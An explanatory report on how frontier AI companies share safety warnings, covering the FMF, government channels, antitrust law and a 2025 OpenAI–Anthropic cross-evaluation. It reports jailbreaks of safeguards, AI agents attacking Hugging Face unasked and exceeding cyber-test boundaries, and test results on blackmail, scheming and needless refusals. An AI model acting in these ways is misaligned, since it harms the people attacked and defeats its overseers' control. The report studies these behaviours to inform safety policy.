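7. **B repairs the weakness.** *Documented only in total:* the FMF reports that shared information has led to improvements at member companies.
8. **B tells A what it found.** *Inferred.*

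The public record is weakest between steps 5 and 7, where outsiders would want evidence that a specific warning led to a specific fix.

### Results of the first year

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* listed improved safety protocols among the things members had shared. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either honest research or an attack. It planned to reveal more about this work later that year.

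In February the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wrote that sharing had "supported" its members' efforts to improve safety. In May it made the stronger claim that sharing had led to "concrete" improvements. Neither the February update nor the May brief contains a count of items shared, an example of a fix or an outside review. The improvements may well be real, but the FMF's own statements are the only evidence readers have.

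Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that OpenAI confirmed in April that it was sharing information about adversarial distillation through the FMF. The channel is therefore in use for at least one problem, in which the companies have a strong commercial interest.

The February update also included a plan to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside the FMF, starting with other frontier developers. In May the FMF was still "working to expand" the arrangement. On 10 September the February update was still the latest item in the news list on the FMF's publications page, so if the pilot had begun by then, the FMF had not announced it there.

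### Telling a government

Governments are not parties to the FMF agreement, so companies deal with them separately. Many developers have voluntary arrangements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Meserole described these arrangements to Congress in June 2026 and cited a May 2026 Guardian report about a deal to let the US government review models before public release.

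That June, President Trump signed an executive order that created more channels. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a Treasury-led clearinghouse that will work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to find software flaws and decide which fixes to distribute first. The Treasury will also help run a voluntary framework for giving models to the government before release. A classified test of cyber ability will determine which models the framework covers.

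A company that sends CAISI a warning can't be sure who will read it, or whether anyone will have time to act. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), in November the centre had a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI), no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that someone had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

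#### The dispute over Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using its model Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic turned the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way around the safeguards.

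Anthropic called this a narrow jailbreak that did not work broadly. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the affair as a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up rules as they went because they had no shared set of facts. Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction.

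Anthropic's description of the letter supports her, since a company can't easily answer a concern that nobody has explained to it. But even if both sides had run the same jailbreak and seen the same output, they could still have disagreed about whether it justified withdrawing a model. They needed a common scale of severity as well as shared facts. The Frontier Model Forum has published a framework for rating how serious a bypass of cyber safeguards is, and Amazon, which helped develop it, said there had been no agreed method before. Such a scale would help only if the government used it too.

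#### A new centre or better channels

Hersman proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center", a permanent body in which government and companies would combine what they know. Companies would report suspicious users, dangerous prompts and outputs, and findings about their models' abilities. Intelligence agencies would tell companies how real attackers and weapons programmes operate, so that they could test for actual threats. The centre would also run classified evaluations and judge whether certain scientific data was too dangerous to publish.

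She would begin with biology. Biological attacks are rare, and much of what governments know about who might attempt one is secret, so a company working alone has to imagine what an attacker would be like. Cyber attacks are common enough that companies can learn a lot about them from their own users and from security firms.

Few company employees could see that intelligence. Security clearances take a long time to get, and Hersman expects them to go only to US citizens. She suggests a small core of cleared experts, who would pass less secret versions of reports, known as "tear lines", to colleagues. Companies would keep identifiable user logs and proprietary information to themselves. Legal protection would cover those who reported in good faith, and "firewalls" would stop the government from using their reports to punish them.

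The firewalls are the hardest part of the proposal. Suppose Anthropic had reported the Fable 5 jailbreak to the centre itself. If the firewall had prevented the government from restricting the model, officials would have had to tolerate a danger they considered serious. If it had let them act, other companies would have had a reason not to report the next jailbreak. A workable rule might allow emergency restrictions but forbid fines or prosecutions based on the report, though even a temporary shutdown can cost a company a great deal.

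The FMF prefers building on existing channels to creating new institutions. Eight days before the order against Anthropic, Meserole advised Congress to make sure those channels could handle information about frontier models, because building on established relationships would be faster. The FMF has an obvious interest in this advice, since it runs one of the channels. Meserole also asked for clear guidance on which information given to the government might become public.

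His argument is strong for cyber security, where companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies have exchanged warnings for years, but weaker for biology. Hersman points out that existing bodies lack the legal powers, secure computers and cleared staff to exchange secret intelligence. CAISSI's troubles since then make it a doubtful base for this work. But Hersman wants the new centre only to fill gaps, so Congress could adopt both ideas by improving the cyber channels and building a small classified one for biological threats.

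#### Cooperation with Britain

American companies also voluntarily share models with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them, often before release. AISI's access depends partly on the US government. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access, and said that only US organisations had the model. However, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director told a parliamentary committee the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

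Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

The US government dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident AISI would be able to test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement would last.

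By early December, AISI had published results for GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI planned to run the same cybersecurity test on other companies' models. So cooperation with OpenAI is working, but the coverage does not show whether Anthropic has resumed giving AISI its most capable models before release.

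### How a channel fails

A busy channel can still do little good. The Frontier Model Forum warns about noise, meaning information that arrives without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient. Suppose a safety team has time to check 20 warnings a week and receives 100, of which five matter. If it picks at random, it will find one of the five on average. If the senders rate severity well enough to put all five in the top 20, it can find them all. The signs of noise are that recipients take longer to open items, send junior staff to meetings, or follow up a shrinking share of warnings with a test or a repair.

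Other items are accurate but arrive too late. The FMF's biological tiers let a company share a vulnerability more widely once it has fixed the flaw, or after a set period such as 12 months. That may suit publication, but a competitor with the same flaw needs to know much sooner. Estimates of ability also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building and securing its hardest cyber test, and The Jakarta Post reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in just over five hours. A channel has this problem if recipients keep replying that they have already fixed the flaw, or if the warnings are about retired models. Putting the date of discovery on every item would let members measure the delay.

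A prompt and important warning doesn't help if the recipient can't act on it. A cleared employee may learn of a threat but be unable to tell the engineers who could stop it. A company may hear that "a model" has a weakness without learning which model or method. In some cases, the FMF's Tier 2 allows no more detail than that. A government office may have too few staff. These recipients tend to acknowledge items and change nothing, or ask repeatedly for the same missing detail. The clearest sign of the problem is that a company finds a flaw in its own model months after someone warned it about that flaw. To prevent this, the sender can ask beforehand who will receive the item, what that person can change, and which details that person needs to do the work.

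## Overcoming legal risk and free-riding

A company that finds a jailbreak that probably works on a competitor's model may not share it, even if it knows whom to tell. Its lawyers may fear that regular talks with a competitor will look like collusion, and its managers may have noticed that the competitor takes more from the exchange than it gives. Clearer law would reassure the lawyers, but the managers would still have to decide whether sharing is worthwhile.

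### What rivals may tell each other

The main American antitrust rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts apply it in two ways, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for AI companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them without weighing their effects on the market. Courts judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against its harms.

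American courts usually judge exchanges of information between competitors under the rule of reason, because an exchange is not in itself an agreement. An exchange can also be evidence of a secret agreement. If two companies tell each other their planned prices and then both raise prices, a court may infer that they agreed to do so.

European law is stricter about exchanging information. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors focus on whether an exchange removes uncertainty about what a competitor will do next. Exchanging future prices, or planned product features that matter to customers, can be a restriction "by object", in which case the Commission doesn't have to prove that the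 exchange had any effect. One company's disclosure can be enough if the other listens without objecting. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it brings benefits which consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

| What A and B do | United States | European Union | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tells B about a jailbreak | Rule of reason, with little to set against the benefit | Usually harmless, because a jailbreak reveals nothing about A's plans | Low |
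| A tells B the unannounced release date of its next model | Rule of reason, but possible evidence of a deal if B then moves its own date | Possibly a restriction by object, because the date reveals A's plans | High |
| A and B agree to slow development | Possibly illegal per se, as a restriction of output | Probably a restriction by object | Very high |

Careless drafting can turn a low-risk item into a high-risk one. If A's engineer adds that the company will fix the jailbreak in the model it plans to release in March, he has also told B the planned release date. A can avoid this by having someone outside the product teams check each item before sharing it.

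B might have a good safety reason to want the date. If A's next model is much better at breaking into networks, B may want to strengthen its own security before criminals get hold of the model. But A can describe the ability without giving the date, or give the date to a government office that can warn others at the right time.

### Protection borrowed from cyber security

Companies in other industries had the same worry about sharing warnings of cyber attacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint policy statement saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical, such as the signature of a malicious program, and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning fits jailbreaks well, but the agencies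 were writing about attacks on computer systems, years before chatbot jailbreaks existed. Their statement also doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

Congress gave firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually called CISA 2015. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the protections for companies that share information about cyber threats under the Act. They are exempt from antitrust liability for sharing with one another, and they keep their trade secrets and legal privilege. Members of the public cannot obtain the information through freedom-of-information laws, and federal agencies may use it only for cyber security. But the Act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges about "future competitive planning", so it would not protect companies that share an unannounced release date.

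It is less clear whether the Act covers jailbreaks. Its definition of a threat indicator includes a method of defeating a security control, and a company could argue that a model's refusals are such a control. This argument is fairly good for a jailbreak that produces working attack code, but much weaker for one that produces instructions for growing a virus, because the virus endangers people and the Act concerns computer systems and the data on them. The FMF's members exchange information about both kinds of jailbreak, so even on a generous reading the Act protects only some of these exchanges.

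The Act was still in force at the start of December 2026, but only until 11 December. Congress had let it expire in the autumn of 2025, revived it in November and let it lapse again at the end of January. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the renewal that President Trump signed on 3 February applied retroactively, so it covered companies that had kept sharing information during the gaps. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes the latest stopgap and identifies Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle to a longer extension. Paul chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act and wants changes to protect free speech.

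MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. As of early November, the Senate had not begun debating its own version. The outcome affects more than the FMF. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, relies on the Act's protections.

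#### Export controls, lawsuits and public records

If an engineer gives controlled technical information to a foreign colleague, American export rules can treat this as an export to the colleague's country, even when both people are in the United States. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, so a company that shares details of a model's dangerous abilities has to consider the nationalities of the people who will receive them. The rules generally don't cover published information. A company could therefore face more legal risk from sending a hazardous detail to six safety teams than from putting it on its website, even though publishing it would be more dangerous.

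A warning can also hurt the company that receives it. If B ignores A's warning and a criminal then uses the same jailbreak, the victim's lawyers will try to use the warning to show that B knew. Under CISA 2015, receiving a threat indicator creates no duty to act on it, but this protects B only where the Act applies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. That rule is sensible for the public, but it gives cautious company lawyers a reason to prefer not to receive warnings. Courts could weaken that incentive by giving companies credit for acting promptly on warnings.

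A company that sends information to a government also risks having it disclosed under public-records law. CISA 2015 exempts shared information about cyber threats. A biological threat model sent to a federal agency would need another exemption, such as those for trade secrets and classified material.

#### What the FMF asked for

In his June 2026 testimony to Congress, Meserole, the FMF's director, asked for guidance on which security information companies can share under existing antitrust and export control law. He added in a footnote that guidance on adversarial distillation would be "especially valuable". He did not ask for an exemption, and said he would not lobby for particular measures.

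The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies with less guidance. In March 2026 Lawfare published a proposal to restore such guidance and state in it that the rule of reason would apply to good-faith safety research. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that by the end of June the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and that several respondents had asked them to protect safety work by AI companies. An inquiry gives a company's lawyers nothing to rely on, but until the agencies publish new guidelines, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular arrangement.

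### When a warning protects profits as well

Adversarial distillation, or copying a rival's model by training on its answers, doesn't fit neatly into the table above. The copier can use many accounts and, when one developer closes them, move to another. Developers could catch more of this copying by sharing descriptions of those accounts, as banks and software firms share the signs of a cyber attack.

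In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about model copying through the FMF, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was doing so, while Anthropic, Google and the FMF declined to comment. People familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the companies were limiting what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

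The security reason is that the copy lacks the original's safeguards. Meserole also warned Congress that foreign states could use copied models to advance their own AI and then attack the United States with it. He said efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless the country also dealt with distillation. Unprotected copies are a real danger, but this last claim goes too far, since a water company that repairs its old software is safer whichever model the attacker uses.

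The companies also stand to gain a great deal of money. Most Chinese developers let people download their models and run them on their own computers, which makes these models cheaper to use than American ones. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Nobody has published a breakdown of that figure, and Bloomberg noted that the three American companies had not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of unauthorised distillation, and all three compete with it for customers.

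The safety and commercial motives are hard to separate because both lead to the same action. A warning that helps Google close a copier's accounts keeps a model without safeguards off the market and also delays a cheaper competitor. The rule that the copier breaks also has both purposes. AI companies let some outsiders distil their models to build products that don't compete with theirs, so whether distillation is "unauthorised" depends partly on competition. The warning harms customers who would have bought the cheaper model, and antitrust law exists largely to protect such customers.

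One way to judge a warning about a copied model is to ask whether the companies would still send it if the copy had all the original's safeguards. If they would, they are mainly protecting their income. They may have every right to do that through lawsuits and their terms of service, but then they shouldn't expect the special treatment given to safety work.

The legal risk also depends on what the companies do with the information. If A tells B that a set of accounts behaves like a copier's, and B investigates and decides for itself, the exchange resembles ordinary cyber-threat sharing. If A and B agree to refuse service to a particular Chinese company, they are starting to organise a boycott, which even CISA 2015 does not permit. Agreeing to raise the price of large orders to discourage copying would be worse still. Guidance that separated these cases would address most of the concern in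 Meserole's footnote. The Trump administration has shown some interest. Partly because of distillation, its 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a body through which companies in one sector exchange warnings.

### When the companies agree to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make their models safer.

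Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing access to its models and staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone. Amodei conceded that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and needed government support, and in a footnote he mentioned government mediation and antitrust waivers.

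OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less worried about the law. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he promised to match the commitment on evaluators and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

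On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want treble damages (three times their losses) and a court order. They argue that people who pay for the companies' models lose out when the models improve more slowly (Associated Press, via Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and describe the alleged deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

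The plaintiffs also use Amodei's remark about waivers against him. They argue that it shows the companies knew their plan was coordination, and that Altman's decision not to wait shows they intended to go ahead anyway. If courts accept this, a company that openly asks whether something is legal will be worse off than one that never asks. The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement. Four companies don't break section 1 by endorsing the same idea and then each deciding what to do about it. Altman's statement was also about safety in general, and adopting the same evaluators doesn't by itself slow a product down.

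#### Why good intentions may not help

An agreement to slow down, if proven, would be in serious legal trouble because it resembles an agreement to restrict output. Felstead cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, under which Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could reply that a badly designed model might endanger everyone, not just the people near a building, and Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to them. But he doubts that any company's lawyers would want to spend years testing that argument in court.

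He applies the law to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which companies test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The companies all investigate, and they resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still delays another company's product. A formal agreement among all of them could be illegal per se. But a pause works best with firm commitments, compliance checks and penalties for cheating, which are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to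 prove that an agreement exists.

European law has a close precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers held technical meetings, and the Commission did not object to some of the work, such as standardising the opening of the tanks that hold the cleaning fluid. The decision shows that companies can form a cartel by limiting technical progress, even if they never fix a price. AI companies' defence would be helped by the fact that they were holding back something that could be dangerous, whereas the carmakers were holding back cleaner exhaust.

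An American waiver would not remove the companies' legal risk in Europe. Under European rules, companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exception. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that Europe has no equivalent authority for them to ask. The Commission can, however, give informal guidance on new questions.

These cases suggest that safety cooperation becomes a restraint on competition once companies stop deciding independently when to release their models. A and B can agree on how to test whether a model can spread through a network, and they can share the results. Each can then announce that it won't release a model that succeeds in more than three runs out of ten. But if they promise each other that neither will release such a model until both have working safeguards, A can no longer decide for itself when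 to release its model, even though the two may have exchanged the same facts. Holland & Knight recommend much the same division, with joint spending on safety research and separate decisions about timing.

#### From a pact to a law

Some critics oppose any waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that pacing would benefit established companies at the expense of new ones. Felstead wants protection for safety work but would keep it narrow so that the companies can't use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

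He thinks the cleanest solution is legislation. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a certain threshold, those who stopped would be obeying the law, and nobody could call their actions a conspiracy. A law would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Amodei made the second point in September, when he wrote that regulation was the most effective way to pace development.

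On 30 November, Amodei (2026) put much more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also slow AI's development of its own successors and allow development to go only as fast as safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the plan includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one, and that regulators could block models they considered unsafe. The article quotes Representative Greg Casar, who thinks the plan is far too weak and wants to ban AI that humans cannot control.

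In September, the second step of Amodei's plan was for companies to coordinate with one another, but his November essay summarised it as democratic governments and industry working together. Whatever his reason, the change moves the plan away from the kind of agreement that section 1 forbids.

Anthropic has meanwhile slowed down on its own, postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also set a 14-day trial period after training each new model, during which staff may not use it for research into the next model's abilities. A company is free to delay its own product, so these steps carry little antitrust risk, but they are expensive if no other company follows. Anthropic also has to be careful about how it encourages others, because the plaintiffs in the September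 case treat a public invitation as the first half of an agreement.

thezvi reports that OpenAI released figures on the "perplexity" of its basic models over time, meaning how badly they predict the next piece of text, and suggested that this could help people follow and pace progress. Publishing the figures gives customers and regulators the same information as competitors, so it is easier to defend than exchanging them privately. But the figures only help a company pace itself if it believes the other companies are measuring honestly.

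### When it pays to keep quiet

Even if the law clearly allowed A and B to share every jailbreak they find, they might not do it. In this example with invented figures, each company finds one jailbreak per round. Sharing it lowers the giver's payoff by 2, because sharing takes staff time and helps a rival. Receiving it raises the recipient's payoff by 5.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
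| **A shares** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
| **A withholds** | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Neither gains |

If they play only once, A does better by withholding, whether or not B shares. It gets 5 rather than 3 if B shares, and 0 rather than -2 if B withholds. The same is true for B, so both withhold and get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had shared. Economists use the term free-riding for benefiting from what others contribute without contributing oneself.

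Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they have future gains to lose. Suppose each values a gain in the next round at nine-tenths of the same gain now (a discount factor of 0.9). If both always share, each gets a total worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30.

A could cheat by taking B's jailbreaks while pretending to have found none. It then gets 5 in every round until B finds out and ends the exchange. If B has a 0.2 chance of finding out in each round, the exchange has a 0.8 chance of continuing to the next. A therefore values each further round at 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, of the one before. Cheating is then worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.72), or 17.9, so A does better by sharing. If the chance of discovery is only 0.05, cheating is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.855), or 34.5, and A does better by cheating. The two strategies are worth the same when the chance is about 0.074.

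The jailbreaks are the same in both cases, but A shares or withholds them depending on how easily B can see what A contributes. A channel therefore needs to make contributions visible to its members. It could record how many items each member sent and how recipients rated them. The ratings matter because a company can raise its count by sending trivial items. When a jailbreak becomes public, the channel's staff could also ask each member when it first learned of it.

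Cooperation also depends on companies valuing later rounds. If A expects its next model to put it so far ahead that it will no longer need B, it will care less about those rounds. With a discount factor of 0.5, sharing for ever is worth only 6, while cheating with a 0.2 chance of discovery is worth 8.3. Sharing is then the better choice only if B would catch A at least two times in three. Rapid progress could therefore weaken cooperation just when companies have more to warn each other about.

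A larger group can make sharing more attractive, since in a group of six each warning helps five other companies. If a warning still costs the giver 2 in total, each member gains 23 a round when everyone shares. That is worth 230 over time, compared with 172 for a cheat who has a 0.05 chance of discovery each round. But this assumes that a discovered cheat loses access to the whole exchange, and in a group of six it is harder to tell who is withholding warnings. The cost may also rise with the number of rivals who benefit. If it is 2 for each recipient, cheating is again the better choice.

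Distillation also changes the payoffs because sharing can directly benefit the sharer. When A tells B about a copier's accounts, B's action also protects A from a cheaper competitor. If that protection is worth 3 to A, A gains 1 by sharing even if B never shares anything in return. This may be why distillation is one of the few subjects on which a member has publicly confirmed sharing information through the FMF. A company that shares a biological jailbreak gets no such benefit, so frequent sharing about distillation is weak evidence that members share the warnings that matter most to the public.

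#### Evidence from cyber security

Economists have studied the same problem among companies that share information about cyber threats. In Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model, from *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), sharing lets companies reach the same level of security for less money, but without further incentives, each company tries to free-ride on the others' spending. Gal-Or and Ghose were more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing is worth more when companies sell similar products, as AI developers do. Both results are mathematical and show what self-interested companies would do under certain assumptions.

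Evidence about what companies have done is patchy. When CISA 2015 lapsed for six weeks in 2025, the effect on sharing appears to have been limited, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Legal protection may matter less than companies say. But companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law, as it did, and because six weeks is a short time to end an established routine.

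The Act did not guarantee sharing even while it was in force. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that threat indicators shared through the government's automated channel had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. Much of the drop occurred because one large contributor, a federal agency with security concerns, stopped participating. A sharing channel can therefore be legal and still depend on one or two participants.

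This evidence fits the idea that companies need more than legal permission to share, but it does not test whether making contributions visible leads them to share more. The FMF could help test this by comparing what members share before and after they can see one another's records. The 2003 model also points to a weakness in relying on such records. A company can free-ride by running fewer tests and waiting for others to find the dangers. It would then have no findings to withhold, and its contribution count could be the same as that of a company that had tested thoroughly and found nothing. To tell the two apart, other members would need to know how thoroughly each had tested its models.

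## Testing one another's models and agreeing on evaluations

A company that reports no dangerous findings may have tested its model thoroughly or hardly at all. Other companies can find out more by studying its published test methods, running a test set it shares in confidence, or testing its model themselves.

### Sharing a method, a test set or a model

Publishing a method takes little effort and reaches the most people. If Company A publishes its test of how well a model spreads through the water company's network, B can run it, and so can a university or a government. Readers learn which abilities A worries about, though not necessarily how A's own model did. Publication can also make the test less reliable. Once its tasks and answers are online, they can end up in the text that developers use to train new models, and a model may then pass by repeating memorized answers.

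Companies can avoid this by describing how they test while keeping the questions private. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report on its members' emerging practices in testing for dangerous abilities. The Forum describes the report as a snapshot because the science is changing quickly. In July 2026 it added a brief on running CBRN and cyber tests in several languages. Shared practices make results easier to compare, but A and B could both follow them and still ask their models very different questions.

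If A gives B the questions themselves, both can run the same test. But the questions could leak, or B could train its model on them. The FMF agreement lets a recipient write training examples to close a safety gap, but once B has trained on A's questions, it can't use them to check that the gap has closed. B could instead train on half the questions and keep the other half for testing.

The best-documented restricted material concerns dual-use prompts. An engineer at a water company and a criminal attacking it might both ask how to find machines that still have their factory passwords. A model that can't tell them apart must either refuse the engineer or help the criminal. The Frontier Model Forum developed guidance and test data on such prompts in cyber security and biology under the sharing agreement. Companies could use a common set of prompts to compare which requests their models refuse.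 In February 2026 the Forum also planned to share tools that are too sensitive to publish. Its publications list, which runs to the end of July, has no title on dual-use prompts, so outsiders can't judge how good the material is.

Testing a rival's model reveals the most, because the tester can follow up a surprising answer and doesn't have to trust the owner's account. It also has the most serious drawbacks. Both companies have to commit staff, and the tester's private questions pass through the owner's computers. The owner usually has to relax some safeguards so that they don't block the test, and relaxing them can be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found its models acting beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests, some of which deliberately use lowered safeguards.

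### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results no longer help anyone choose a model, but they are still useful for designing the next exercise.

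Both companies used the public API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Each relaxed some of the safety filters outside the model, so the results don't show how ChatGPT or the Claude app would have behaved. OpenAI could read the reasoning that the Claude models wrote before answering, and published extracts from it, but Anthropic could not use tests that required the OpenAI models' private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its tools were not compatible with that model's interface.

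Most of the tests measured propensities, meaning what a model tends to do in a difficult situation, whereas the Forum's capability assessments measure what a model is able to do. A company could learn from the 2025 results whether a model was inclined to help a criminal, but not whether that help would get him through the water company's network.

Anthropic mainly had one Claude model play the user and invent situations, while another scored the conversations. OpenAI used its existing test sets, including one for "scheming", in which a model deceives people or works against their instructions.

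| Test | Tester | Main result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from a simulated user | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help, including with drugs, bombs and planning attacks; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more careful | Filters outside the model might have stopped much of this |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 | The situations were extreme |
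| Blackmail in a fictional company | Anthropic | 9% of runs for o3, 1% for o4-mini | Anthropic had to change the scenario for these two models |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 | The test was too easy to separate them |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more errors | With web access, the models score very well |
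| Scheming, in 13 situations run 100 times each | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall | OpenAI had developed most of the situations against its own smaller models |

Anthropic found no model "egregiously misaligned", but it saw worrying behaviour from all of them in its simulations. It judged o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as its own models or better, and OpenAI found the Claude models best at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them. These favourable findings suggest that neither company used the exercise mainly to embarrass the other. But the two exchanged results before publication, and each knew the other was about to publish findings about its models, which may have encouraged politeness.

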